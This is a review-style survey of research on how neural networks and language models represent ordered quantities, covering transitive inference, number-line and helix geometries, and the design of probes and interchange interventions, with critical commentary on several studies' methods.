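Kay, Biderman and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent neural dynamics and geometry for generalization in a transitive inference task*, tested several types of network on seven items, each represented by a random vector. All 100 logistic regressions and all 100 feedforward networks with hidden layers generalized perfectly. They also trained recurrent networks, which received the two items one after the other, with a delay between them. With strong penalties on weights and activity, all of the recurrent networks generalized too. Without penalties and with large initial weights, 162 of 200 generalized when all weights were trained, and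 65 of 200 when the input weights were fixed. All of these networks answered the training pairs correctly, so perfect training accuracy does not show that a network has learned a consistent order.

Exceptions to the ranking make the task harder. Cheng and Lippl used a nine-item list in which each item beats the next, but item 6 also beats item 4, so items 4, 5 and 6 form a loop. No set of scores can fit all three comparisons in the loop, so a network has to memorize part of it. According to their theory, the scores tend to run backward inside the loop. This pushes the scores of the items before and after it closer together and can even rank item 7 above item 3.

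They then fine-tuned four small language models from the Llama 3.2 and Qwen3.5 families on rankings of sports teams and poker hands. When the rankings contained no exception, the models generalized successfully. When the rankings contained one, the models were broadly above chance on untrained pairs on the same side of the loop, but their comparisons across it ranged from accurate to systematically wrong. In Qwen3.5-4B, strong regularization pushed accuracy below chance for comparing items 3 and 7 but never for comparing items 1 and 3, as the theory predicts.

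### A line inside a small transformer

In *Emergent Ordinal Geometry in Transformers Trained on Local Comparisons*, Singh (2026) trained one-layer transformers on lists of 10, 15 and 20 items to find learned scores inside them. Each item was a separate token with its own learned vector, or embedding. The models had two attention heads and a residual stream of 32 dimensions, or 64 for the 20-item list. For the 15-item list, Singh trained a model on the 14 neighboring pairs and tested it on the other 91. Each pair appeared in both orders, giving 28 training examples and 182 test examples.

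Accuracy on the training pairs reached its maximum almost immediately. Accuracy on distant pairs rose later, while the embeddings moved toward a line. When accuracy on distant pairs peaked, the positions of the 15 items on the first principal component had a correlation of 0.96 with their true ranks, compared with an essentially random relationship at the start of training. This is better evidence of order than a fitted axis would be, because PCA uses no labels.

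The models also showed the symbolic distance effect. The gap between the output scores for the right and wrong answers and the items' separation on the principal component both grew with the distance between the items' ranks, even when accuracy was at its ceiling.

After the peak, both the accuracy on distant pairs and the linearity of the embeddings declined, although training continued with the same settings. Singh uses the distant pairs themselves to find the peak and reports every result there, so the figures probably overstate how well a typical checkpoint performs.

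Models trained without weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at each step, never formed the line. But transitive inference doesn't always require weight decay. Kay and colleagues found that 192 of 200 fully trainable recurrent networks generalized with no penalties and moderately large initial weights. Gradient descent can favor small weights by itself. Cheng and Lippl note that training a linear readout from zero leads to the smallest weights that fit the data.

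### Why a line forms and why its ends stretch

Singh explains the line with a minimum-norm argument. Each item's score is the dot product of its embedding with a fixed unit vector **w**. Training requires neighboring scores to differ by at least a margin *γ*, and weight decay favors the embeddings with the smallest total squared length.

Any part of an embedding perpendicular to **w** adds to its length without changing its score, so in the best solution all the embeddings lie on a single line along **w**. The sum of the squared scores is smallest when neighboring scores differ by exactly *γ* and the scores are centered on zero. For example, five items with a margin of 1 get the scores −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, whose squares add up to 10.

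In the trained models, the middle items were closer together and the two end items farther out than even spacing would put them. Singh attributes this to the same minimum-norm principle, arguing that an end item has only one neighbor and so can move outward with a smaller increase in norm.

But the stated problem already has just one constraint for each end item, and its only solution is evenly spaced. Moving both ends out by 0.5 gives −2.5, −1, 0, 1 and 2.5. These scores meet every constraint, but their squares add up to 14.5, compared with 10 for the evenly spaced scores, and wider gaps have no benefit in this problem. The stretched ends therefore need another explanation.

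One likely cause is the loss function. Singh's proof assumes a fixed margin, but the models were trained with cross-entropy, a loss that keeps falling as the margin grows. Each gap then widens until the added norm outweighs the reduction in loss. Widening a middle gap adds more to the norm than widening an end gap, because every item beyond the middle gap moves outward, while widening an end gap moves only one item. In the five-item example, pushing out the top item alone increases the sum of squares at a rate of 4 per unit, compared with 6 for pushing out the top two.

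Partial memorization has a similar effect. In Cheng and Lippl's model, training minimizes 2/(1 − *α*) times the sum of the squared scores plus 1/*α* times the sum of the squared pair-specific corrections. A correction can make up for a gap that is too small, which reduces the norm most in the middle of the list. The table gives the best scores for five items in each case.

| What training minimizes | Scores | Middle gaps | End gaps |
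|---|---|---|---|
| Squared scores, with every margin at least 1 | −2, −1, 0, 1, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy on neighbors plus 0.01 times the squared scores | −4.31, −1.95, 0, 1.95, 4.31 | 1.95 | 2.36 |
| Cheng and Lippl's cost with *α* = 0.2 and exact targets of 1 | −0.91, −0.36, 0, 0.36, 0.91 | 0.36 | 0.55 |

Both alternatives stretch the ends, but they are far simpler than Singh's models, which include attention and an MLP and had not settled into a stable solution when Singh measured them. If the cross-entropy explanation is right, an experiment should show the stretch shrinking relative to the gaps as weight decay gets weaker. The stretch should also disappear under mild weight decay if the loss stops decreasing once margins exceed a fixed size.

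Singh links the stretched ends to an effect in people and animals, who judge pairs more easily when they include an end item. *Transitive Inference Remains Despite Overtraining on Premise Pair C+D-* describes animals performing better near the ends of a list than in the middle. Stretched scores would produce this pattern, but so would learning that one end item always wins and the other always loses.

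### Digits, months and sizes in a language model

Singh also looked for rank lines in Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model that Alibaba released in 2024, without training it further. Singh gave the model single items from three ordered sets: the digits 0 to 9, the twelve months, and size adjectives from "tiny" to "gigantic". When a word had several tokens, Singh averaged the residual stream over them.

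The digits followed their numerical order along the second principal component, with a correlation of about 0.81. The first component mainly separated 0 from the other digits. Singh calls the digits the most cleanly ordered set in one passage and the size adjectives in another. Months had the weakest correlation, at 0.41. The correlations were roughly constant across layers, which makes sense because the model had already learned these orders.

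Singh takes the weak correlation for months, 0.41, as a sign that the model represents the calendar as a cycle, but the correlation is not enough to establish this. If the months were evenly spaced around a ring, their correlation with rank along a single direction could be anything from 0 to 0.79, depending on the direction. Unordered points could also easily produce 0.41, since a correlation among twelve points has to exceed about 0.58 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Plotting the months in two dimensions would be a better test, as it is for the circular codes researchers have found for numbers.

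Singh also fitted a linear probe for rank to each set and tested it on held-out items. For digits, the results were unstable and, in some middle layers, worse than predicting the average rank every time. The three probe directions were nearly at right angles to each other, with cosines below 0.2 in absolute value at every layer. Singh concludes that the model has a separate axis for each kind of order.

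This evidence is weak. The residual stream has 1,536 dimensions, where even two random directions are nearly perpendicular, and Singh fit each probe to only about a dozen items. Features of individual words could dominate such a probe and hide a smaller component common to all three sets. Singh did not change activations along any of these directions, so the study does not show whether the model uses them to compare items.

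### Joining two lists

In *Neural knowledge assembly in humans and neural networks*, Nelli, Braun and colleagues (2023) compared how a neural network and people's brains represent a learned order. They taught 34 people to rank twelve unfamiliar objects by an invented property, "brispiness". The objects formed two lists of six, and participants trained only on pairs of neighbors within each list. Afterward, they were right on 86% of trained pairs and 97% of untrained pairs from the same list, so, like the macaques, they did worst on neighbors.

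A feedforward network showed the same pattern when the researchers stopped its training, and it scored 79% on trained pairs and 98% on untrained ones. To examine its magnitude code, they gave it one object at a time. The objects in each list formed a line in hidden space, and the two lines overlapped, so the third object in one list had nearly the same position as the third object in the other.

Brain scans of parietal and prefrontal areas also showed two overlapping lines. The lines were curved, and the end items tended to be farther from their neighbors than the middle items were, much as in Singh's models.

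Nelli and colleagues' network succeeded even though it had learned in the rich regime, in which Lippl and colleagues found poor generalization. One possible reason is that it was built with symmetric input weights, which link an object's code on the left to its code on the right, whereas a standard network has to learn this link.

In the second part of the experiment, participants learned in 20 trials that the lowest object of one list ranked above the highest of the other. On average, their choices then followed a single order of twelve objects, and the scans showed a single, longer line. But a sizable group kept treating the lists as separate and remembered the new comparison as an exception.

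Nelli and colleagues had to modify gradient descent before their network could reorganize this quickly. *AutoHebb* (Levine, van Dijk and Kay, 2026) reports that a different kind of network, which adjusts some of its own weights after each answer, can also combine lists quickly without being trained specifically to do so.

### Stored ranks and step-by-step chaining

A learner doesn't need stored ranks if it has the comparisons available when answering a question. Someone who reads that Ana is older than Ben, Ben is older than Cleo, and Cleo is older than Dev can connect the statements to work out that Ana is older than Dev. Psychologists have proposed both stored ranks and connected comparisons as explanations of human transitive inference. *Asymmetric reinforcement learning facilitates human inference of transitive relations* (Ciranka et al., 2022) contrasts theories in which people learn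 a value for each item with theories that rely on more explicit memory.

Russin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric and algebraic inference in humans and neural networks*, argue that people and neural networks use both a geometric strategy, comparing stored ranks, and an algebraic strategy, chaining statements. The two strategies predict opposite effects of distance between ranks.

Suppose learned ranks are one unit apart and each has normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Comparing two ranks then gives the right answer 76% of the time for neighbors, 92% at distance 2 and 99.8% at distance 4. If the answer instead comes from a chain of steps that each have a 95% chance of success, the chance of completing the chain without an error falls from 95% to 90% and then 81% over the same distances.

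Russin and colleagues first trained transformers to solve transitive inference problems in explicit steps, then fine-tuned them on one order of seven items. When tested on these items without useful statements in the input, the models were more accurate on pairs farther apart in the order. When tested on new items with the relevant comparisons in the input, they were less accurate on pairs farther apart and needed more steps to solve them. Forty people showed the same two patterns in accuracy, and they took longer on distant pairs only when the items were new.

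The small transformers were trained on step-by-step reasoning, so it is not surprising that they needed more steps. Results from existing language models are more informative. Russin and colleagues had these models compare familiar items, such as countries by population, and also compare the heights of invented people, using relative heights given in the prompt. In 15 of 18 models, accuracy rose with the distance between two items in the ordering when the items were familiar, and fell with distance when they were invented people.

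The test with familiar items supports the idea that the models store ranks, but it doesn't show that they inferred those ranks from neighboring pairs. Their training text may have included direct comparisons or the population figures themselves.

The two strategies can conflict when a prompt contradicts what a model has learned. In 81 of 110 combinations of a model and a property, direct answers were more accurate when the prompt agreed with the real order than when it reversed that order. Step-by-step reasoning improved accuracy on reversed orders in 98 of the 110. People comparing animals by weight also did better on distant pairs when the statements matched reality and worse when the statements gave a shuffled order.

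To test the mechanisms directly, Russin and colleagues identified the direction in the networks' activations that encoded the familiar order and erased it at every layer. In both the small transformers and Qwen3-32B, this reduced accuracy on familiar items but had little effect on answers given after step-by-step reasoning.

They then disabled attention heads that read the relevant statements, two in each small transformer and 32 in Qwen3-32B. This lowered accuracy after reasoning but barely changed accuracy on familiar items, the opposite of the earlier intervention's effect. Together, the two interventions are stronger evidence that networks use a rank direction than Singh's measurements are. However, the main results for Qwen3-32B come from a single property, the populations of US states.

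The strategies may also compete during learning. When Russin and colleagues disabled two of a transformer's statement-reading heads while it learned a fixed order, the transformer later did better on pairs from that order that it had not been trained on. They compare this with an earlier study in which people who took midazolam, a drug that temporarily impairs explicit memory, did better on new pairs. That study had only 11 people in each drug group.

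Which strategy a network learns depends on its training data. Russin and colleagues trained transformers on 100 different orders of the same items and varied how often each order appeared. The networks became better at recalling familiar ranks when a few orders dominated, and better at reasoning from statements about new items when the orders were about equally common. When the frequencies were moderately uneven, the same network did well at both. Fine-tuning on several orders reduced accuracy on familiar items more when the orders conflicted than when each order had its own items, as one would expect if an item can hold only one position on a line.

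## Number magnitude in language models

A language model learns the order of numbers from text, which mixes direct comparisons with prices, dates, page numbers and sums. This makes it hard to predict from the training task how the model will encode magnitude. Researchers have reported straight lines, compressed lines, curves and helices, sometimes in the same model. Some of these reports conflict only because their methods detect different parts of the same activations.

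### Fitting and scoring a probe

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, used a typical procedure. They gave language models questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" and recorded the residual stream at the last token of each number. For each layer they fitted a linear probe, which multiplies the activation vector **h** by a weight vector **w** and adds a constant *b*. The target was the number's base-2 logarithm, so a prediction that is 1 too high means a number twice too large. The fit minimizes

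Σ (log₂ *xᵢ* − **w** · **hᵢ** − *b*)² + λ|**w**|²,

where the second term, with λ = 1, penalizes large weights. Yuchi and colleagues fitted the probes on 8,000 problems, used 1,600 more to choose the best layer, and scored that layer's probe on a final 1,600.

The usual score is R², which is 1 minus the ratio of the squared errors to the squared deviations from the mean. It is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for a probe that always predicts the average, and negative for a probe that does worse. Yuchi and colleagues also turned the median error into a percentage. An error of 0.033 doublings, for example, is a relative error of 2^0.033 − 1, or 2.3%.

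### Why a perfect fit can mean nothing

A probe with *d* weights and a constant has *d* + 1 adjustable numbers, so it can exactly fit any targets the analyst assigns to *N* points in general position (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on) if *N* is at most *d* + 1. For example, at the points (0,0), (1,0) and (0,1), the weights 1 and 2 with a constant of 1 give the values 1, 2 and 3, while the weights −2 and −1 with a constant of 3 give 3, 1 and 2.

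A probe on the residual stream can fit ten digits in any of their 3,628,800 possible orders. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, had this problem with 26 numbers in 4,096 dimensions. The probe's R² was 1.0 at every layer, so the fit could not show which layer encoded magnitude best. As a harder test, Cacioli required the first principal component of the 26 average activations to correlate above 0.8 with the logarithms of the numbers.

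Recording each digit in a thousand sentences doesn't solve the problem of fitting a probe to only ten numbers. The thousand activations for 7, for example, may form a tight cluster, and the probe then has ten clusters to fit instead of ten thousand separate points.

Leaving whole numbers out of a probe's training data helps test whether a layer encodes their order. Suppose each digit from 1 to 9 activates its own hidden unit and no other, so the layer contains no order. A probe trained on all nine digits can still fit their ranks perfectly. But if the analyst leaves out one digit, the weight on its unit stays at zero, and the probe predicts the average of the other eight, which is 4.5 for a left-out 9 and 5.5 for a left-out 1. When each digit is left out in turn, the predictions run in exactly reverse order and R² is −0.27. Singh's held-out probes for digits in Qwen2.5-1.5B sometimes did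 worse than predicting the average, and they may have failed for a similar reason.

The other main control is to train the probe on shuffled labels. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorizing each word's label. They called a probe selective if it did well on the real task and badly on the control task. A probe that can fit any ordering of the ten digits would do equally well on real and shuffled ranks, so its selectivity would be zero.

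With enough data, probes trained on the true labels can clearly outperform control probes trained on shuffled labels. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), probes for whether a running count was odd or even were at least 99.97% accurate, while the control probes stayed within 0.2 percentage points of 50%. Such controls don't show what shape the numbers form, because projecting onto a probe's direction discards everything at right angles to that direction.

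### Lines, even and compressed

In *Exploring Internal Numeracy in Language Models*, Wennberg and Henter (2024) found evidence of a number line in ALBERT, an older family of language models, without fitting a direction to number values. They applied PCA to the learned embeddings of eight ALBERT models. The numerals 0 to 20 and the corresponding words formed two separate clusters, with values generally increasing in the same direction in both. The numbers from 1 to 100 traced a horseshoe, with larger numbers closer together.

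Yuchi and colleagues found a more precise linear encoding of magnitude in newer models. In Mistral-7B, a single probe for ordinary and scientific notation reached an R² above 0.998, with a median relative error of about 2.3%. The numbers had two to nine digits, so if they were spread evenly within each length, a probe that used only the number of digits would still reach an R² of about 0.99. Its median relative error would be about 58%, however, so the 2.3% is good evidence that the layer encodes much more than length.

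Part of this precision came from the fixed prompt. On numbers in scientific papers, R² was 0.51 and the median relative error was 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers play more roles in real text and that the model may represent these roles in different subspaces. A probe trained only on ordinary notation had an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and a probe trained only on scientific notation had an R² of 0.34 on ordinary notation. The combined probe shows that some direction works for both notations, but training on only one won't necessarily find it.

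These results don't show whether the model's own scale is logarithmic, because their target was a logarithm and a supervised probe tends to take on the scale of its target. In *Number Representations in LLMs*, for example, AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025) measured the factor by which the gap between groups of numbers grew with each power of ten. This factor is 1 on a logarithmic scale and 10 on a linear one. Along the first principal component, it was between 0.54 and 1.33 in six models. Along a direction fitted to the numbers themselves by partial least squares, a supervised method, it was between 1.15 and 14.87.

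AlQuabeh and colleagues also ran the analysis on random strings of letters, which they treated as base-26 numbers with arbitrary values for the letters. The supervised direction ordered these strings with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.93, at least as well as it ordered actual numbers in three of the six models. The strings varied in length, and longer strings have larger values in base 26, so the model's encoding of length probably accounts for much of this order. Length could help order actual numbers in the same way. PCA showed a larger gap between numbers and letters in some models, with 0.95 for numbers and 0.11 for letters in GPT-2 Large, but in Llama-3.1-8B it ordered the letters better than the numbers.

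Cacioli measured the distances between activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, each in five sentences. This avoided having to choose a direction. If the scale is even, the distance between two numbers should depend on their difference. If it is logarithmic, the distance should depend on their ratio, so 10 and 20 should be as far apart as 100 and 200. In the later half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's layers, logarithmic distances accounted for 83% to 88% of the variance at their best, and even spacing for 14% to 32%. The logarithmic model also fit better than even spacing at every layer tested in Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, although its fit was weaker in Qwen. Cacioli notes that other smooth forms of compression would give similar results.

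A possible cause is how often numbers appear in text. If the frequency of a number is proportional to 1/*n*, the numbers from 100 to 200 appear about as often in total as those from 10 to 20. A model with limited precision would then benefit from giving both ranges equal space. Cacioli found a frequency proportional to 1/*n*^0.77 in six million whole numbers from web pages, which is close to 1/*n*. This evidence is only correlational, because Cacioli did not train models on text with other frequencies.

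Compression can also depend on the task. In *The Representational Geometry of Number*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) collected activations for the digits 1 to 9 in sentences about quantity, comparison, arithmetic and other topics. On a compressed scale, the activations for 8 and 9 should be more alike than those for 1 and 2. BERT, an older model, showed this effect in every task they tested for it. Qwen2.5-Math showed it in sentences about larger numbers and successors but not in sentences about smaller numbers and predecessors.

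The arrangement of the digits was otherwise stable across tasks. After rotating, scaling and shifting the digits from one task to match another, Hu and colleagues found an average mismatch of about 0.01, compared with 0.08 to 0.27 when they shuffled the digit labels.

They also found that in Qwen2.5-Math the direction separating odd from even numbers was nearly perpendicular to the magnitude direction (88.8°), while the direction separating primes from composites was at 68.8° to it. The values of the digits alone would produce this kind of difference. Odd and even digits from 1 to 9 both average 5, so the difference between the two groups has no component along an evenly spaced number line. The primes average 4.25 and the composites 6.75, so the difference between them has a component along that line.

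### Decoding which number is larger

Yuchi and colleagues trained a second kind of probe, a linear classifier that predicts whether the first number is larger. They applied it to the hidden state at the last token of the question, by which point the model has read both numbers. On new problems, the classifier's accuracy was between 93.5% and 98.9% in seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The models themselves answered correctly only 50% to 70% of the time, although they made no errors when both numbers were in the same notation.

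The classifier may be decoding a relation code. Comparing the sizes predicted by the magnitude probes was less accurate in every model when the numbers differed by less than a factor of two, and no better than chance when they differed by less than about 15%. In four of the seven models, the classifier did much better than this comparison on close pairs. The probes' poor results are surprising given their median error of 2.3% on Mistral-7B, but that error was measured on whole numbers, while this test used numbers with decimals in all seven models.

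The gap between the models' accuracy of 50–70% and the classifiers' accuracy of over 93% overstates how much information the models encode but don't use in their answers, because the classifiers were trained on 8,000 labeled problems and the models saw only one worked example. Llama-2-7B always chose the position that held the answer in that example, regardless of the numbers. When Yuchi and colleagues fine-tuned the models on the same 8,000 problems, average accuracy rose from 57.3% to 91.6%, which reduced the gap with the classifiers' 96.4% average from 39 points to about 5. Adding the classifiers' training objective to the fine-tuning raised the models' average accuracy to 94.8%, although one model did slightly worse.

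Cacioli's models had logarithmic geometry for durations and distances too, but did no better than chance when asked which of two durations or distances was longer. The questions mixed units, and the activations for "120 seconds" and "2 minutes" lay in different places, so the models may have failed at converting the units rather than at comparing the quantities.

### Curves tiled by preferred ranges

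Some quantities that a model tracks never appear as numbers in the text. To continue text wrapped at a fixed width, for example, a model has to count the characters since the last line break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues studied this count in Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026). A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

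Gurnee and colleagues found that a language model represents counts along a curve that is far from straight. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150 and applied PCA to the averages. A straight line would require only one component, but capturing 95% of the variance took six. In the first three components, the averages formed a twisting curve like a helix.

Gurnee and colleagues then looked for features, which are directions from a large learned dictionary that describes each activation vector as a sum of a few entries. Ten features covered the curve, each active over a range of character counts. Neighboring ranges overlapped, so most counts activated two features. For example, one feature was active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65. The ranges widened as the count increased, which is another form of compression.

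A weighted sum can recover a count from features that each peak at a different value. Suppose one feature peaks at 10 and the next at 20, and each fades linearly to zero at the other's peak. A count of 13 then gives activations of 0.7 and 0.3. Multiplying each activation by its feature's peak and adding the results gives 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20 = 13. A linear probe can learn these weights, so a high R² does not show that any single feature rises steadily with the count.

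*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) describes two neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that respond to number magnitude in different ways. One was most active for numbers near 18, while the other's activity changed steadily in one direction as numbers increased. Both responded almost identically to digits and number words.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that a curve lets the model distinguish neighboring counts without using very large activations. If 150 evenly spaced points on a line must lie within 1 of the origin, neighbors can be at most 2/149, or about 0.013, apart. Around a circle of radius 1, they are about 0.042 apart. A curve that winds through six dimensions can be longer still. A curve also lets an attention head rotate one count to line up with another, which matters for comparing the count with the line width.

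Packing a long curve into a few dimensions causes what Gurnee and colleagues call ringing. As the difference between two counts grows, the similarity of their activations falls below zero and then rises again. A count's activation can therefore be more similar to a distant count's than to a closer one's, so similarity is an unreliable guide to order when a curve bends this much.

The model uses this curve to predict line breaks. In one prompt where the current line had 42 characters, Gurnee and colleagues replaced the average activation for 42 with the average for another count, within the six dimensions, and the model changed its prediction of whether to break the line. Removing these dimensions had a large effect on predictions only where the next token was a line break. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports a similar helix-like curve for the same task. Removing that curve's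 three main directions at one layer sharply increased line-breaking errors.

### Where the pattern fails

Bassi and Tomar (2026), in *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, looked for such curves in Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-4B on four tasks: the nesting depth of brackets, the indentation of Python code, the row and column in a table, and the power of ten of numbers in web text. The table gives the number of principal components needed to explain 90% of the variance between average activations, and the probes' scores on held-out data.

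| Quantity | Components for 90% | Held-out score |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 1 | 53–57% accuracy |
| Table column | 1 | 98–100% accuracy |
| Indentation | 2–3 | 94–95% accuracy |
| Table row | 1–4 | 75–82% accuracy |
| Power of ten | 4–5 | R² of 0.54–0.69 |

Bassi and Tomar interpret the single dominant component they found for brackets and table columns as a replication of Gurnee and colleagues' character-count curve. But that curve needed six components, and averages that need only one lie close to a straight line. For brackets, even an ordered line is doubtful, because in Gemma-2-2B depth 0 had its own direction while depths 2 to 10 were nearly identical. One outlier and a tight cluster also produce a single dominant component, even if the cluster has no internal order. The bracket probes had also overfitted badly, with at least 99% accuracy on their training data.

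Features that prefer a particular range were clearest for brackets. In Gemma-2-2B, up to 15 of the 20 features that varied most with depth peaked strongly. Bassi and Tomar could look for these features only in the Gemma models, because no suitable dictionary existed for Qwen3-4B.

Numbers were the clear failure. Their averages showed no obvious order in the principal components, and none of the top 20 features rose or fell steadily with magnitude in either Gemma model. The probes had an R² above 0.93 on training data but only 0.54 to 0.69 on new data, and in deeper layers of Gemma-2-9B the R² on new data was negative. Yuchi and colleagues found a similar R² of 0.51 on scientific papers. In both studies, one direction accounted for only part of the variation in magnitude in natural text, and the nearly perfect line appeared only with a fixed prompt.

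Bassi and Tomar suggest that a clean one-dimensional code forms when the model can compute the quantity from the current token alone. This explanation doesn't fit the cases well. An opening bracket can occur at any depth, so its depth depends on the brackets before it. The character count has the cleanest curve of all the cases, yet it depends on every token since the last line break.

### Circles and helices

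Numbers in base 10 also have properties that repeat, such as their last digit and whether they are even. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found similar repeating patterns in how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama-3.1-8B represent numbers. They modeled the activation for a number *a* as a weighted combination of *a* itself and, for each period *T* of 2, 5, 10 and 100, the pair cos(2π*a*/*T*) and sin(2π*a*/*T*). Each pair places the numbers around a circle. Adding the linear term turns the circles into what they call a generalized helix.

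The helix model predicts activations from numbers, so it can't use thousands of dimensions as a magnitude probe can. It fits a hundred numbers with nine terms. To test the fit, Kantamneni and Tegmark used an interchange intervention, which copies part of the activations from one input's run into another's. They ran an addition problem with the wrong first number and replaced the activation for that number with the helix's prediction for the right one. In GPT-J, this raised the output score of the correct sum by 7.21, compared with 8.34 for copying the whole activation and 6.13 for copying nine principal components. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order had no such effect.

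The helix only partly describes the number code. Principal components did better than the helix on integer division by 5, multiplication by 1.5 and solving a simple equation. GPT-J's first principal component also jumped at 100, so the linear trend for numbers up to 99 doesn't continue smoothly into three-digit numbers.

The circles alone can't put all the numbers in order. On a circle with period 10, the numbers 3, 13 and 23 occupy the same point. Adding the circles with periods 2 and 5 doesn't separate them, because those circles also repeat every ten numbers. The circle with period 100 gives each number from 0 to 99 its own position but places 99 next to 0.

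No direction through these four circles ranks the numbers from 0 to 99. If one did, the average projection over ten consecutive numbers would keep rising from 0–9 to 90–99. But the circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 average to zero over any ten consecutive numbers, leaving only a wave with period 100, which can rise for at most half its period. Ranking all hundred numbers along one direction therefore requires another component, such as the helix's linear term. A nonlinear readout could instead compare the tens digits and then the units.

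### Which shapes are compatible

These codes differ in how far apart they place the same two numbers. In the table, the circle has a radius of 1 and a period of 10, and the helix combines that circle with a line that rises by 0.1 per number.

| Code for *n* | Distance from 1 to 2 | From 91 to 92 | From 1 to 11 | Does one direction rank all numbers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even line, *n* | 1 | 1 | 10 | yes |
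| Logarithmic line, log₂ *n* | 1 | 0.016 | 3.46 | yes |
| Circle | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0 | no |
| Helix | 0.63 | 0.63 | 1 | yes |

Projecting evenly spaced points on a helix onto its axis gives evenly spaced points on a line, so a linear probe can reach an R² of 1 even though the helix is curved. More generally, a direction ranks all the points on a curve if the curve always moves forward along that direction, however much it twists sideways. A ring has no such direction, but a horseshoe in a plane has one if its heading turns through less than 180°.

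*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (2026) summarizes a theoretical result by Modell and colleagues that explains why these shapes are related. If the mapping from a concept to activations is continuous and one-to-one, the activations have the same topology as the concept. A range of magnitudes then becomes a curve with two ends, whether straight, compressed or twisted, and a cycle becomes a closed loop. Position along the curve still gives the order of the magnitudes, even if no single direction ranks all the points.

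A logarithmic scale is harder to reconcile with Kantamneni and Tegmark's helix. If the helix's circles are round and perpendicular to its line, the distance between two numbers depends only on their difference, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 91 and 92. Replacing the number *a* with its logarithm in the linear term would allow both the circles and the compression of larger numbers.

Cacioli's data can't settle whether language models encode numbers periodically, even though a logarithmic or power-law scale fit well enough that Cacioli didn't run the planned search for periodic structure. Of the 26 numbers, 16 were multiples of ten, which all fall at the same point on a circle with period 2, 5 or 10. A better test would measure the distances between neighboring numbers throughout the range from 1 to 99.

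A model that encodes numbers both linearly and as a helix may use only one of these codes for a given task. The helix matters for addition, but *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) reports that Qwen compares numbers using linear representations.

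## How a language model compares two numbers

A probe can succeed on activations that a model never uses, so researchers also change activations and check whether the model's answer changes as predicted. Russin and colleagues erased a rank direction. Studies of number comparison more often copy activations from one run of the model into another, as Kantamneni and Tegmark did for addition.

### Swapping activations between runs

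The basic method is activation patching. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains it with two landmarks. A researcher runs a language model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and saves the output of one component, such as an attention head. They then run the model on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that component's output with the saved one. If the model now completes the sentence with "Paris" instead of "Rome", the component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

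When researchers use the same operation to test a hypothesis about the whole computation, they usually call it an interchange intervention. The run they change is the base, and the run they copy from is the source. The hypothesis is a simple algorithm, such as "store *a*, store *b*, and answer 'greater' if *a* is larger". For the base (2, 5) and the source (9, 12), replacing the algorithm's *a* with the source's value gives (9, 5), so the algorithm predicts "greater". This is a strong test because the network answers "less" to both original inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts.

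The researcher also has to know where the network stores *a*. Suppose two hidden units compute h1 = *a* + *b* and h2 = *a* − *b*, and the network answers "greater" when h2 is positive. Suppose also that (h1, h2) is (7, −3) for the base and (21, −3) for the source. Copying h1 alone from the source gives (21, −3), and copying h2 alone gives (7, −3), so neither swap changes the answer.

The layer does contain *a*, because h1 + h2 = 2*a*, but it encodes *a* along a direction that combines both units. To swap only the part along a direction **w** of length 1, the researcher computes

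**h**_new = **h**_base + [**w** · (**h**_source − **h**_base)] **w**.

With **w** = (1, 1)/√2, this adds 7 to each unit and gives (14, 4), the hidden point for *a* = 9 and *b* = 5. The network now outputs "greater", as predicted.

### Learning the direction

The right direction in a layer with thousands of units cannot be guessed, so distributed alignment search learns it by gradient descent. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced this method in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*. It keeps the network's weights fixed and adjusts only the direction, or a set of perpendicular directions, until swaps along it produce the predicted answers as often as possible. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis, with a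 leftover subspace for activity that does not affect behavior.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues first applied the search to a network that received two pairs of objects and had to say whether both pairs matched or both differed. They found directions for "the left pair is equal" and "the right pair is equal" with an accuracy of 100%, while the best match using groups of individual units reached 73%. They then looked for the identity of the left pair's first object within the directions for that pair and did no better than chance (51%), so the network's code for "same" did not contain the objects themselves.

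Their second example was an ordered relation: whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". They looked for a subspace encoding this relation in a version of the language model BERT. Swaps again matched the predictions perfectly, but this time the second search succeeded, with an accuracy of up to 98%. The subspace held separate codes for the two words, which together determine the relation. A layer can therefore get a perfect score for a relation even if it only stores the two items side by side.

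The search can also succeed on networks that cannot do the task. Geiger and colleagues applied it to networks with random weights, which performed at chance. The search did no better than chance in small layers, but scored above chance once the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-dimensional input. They take this as a check that the search cannot build new behavior out of random structure, which seems right for small layers but less reassuring for large ones. Restricting the search to directions is also an assumption. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that if arbitrary nonlinear transformations are allowed, any network can be matched to any algorithm under reasonable conditions.

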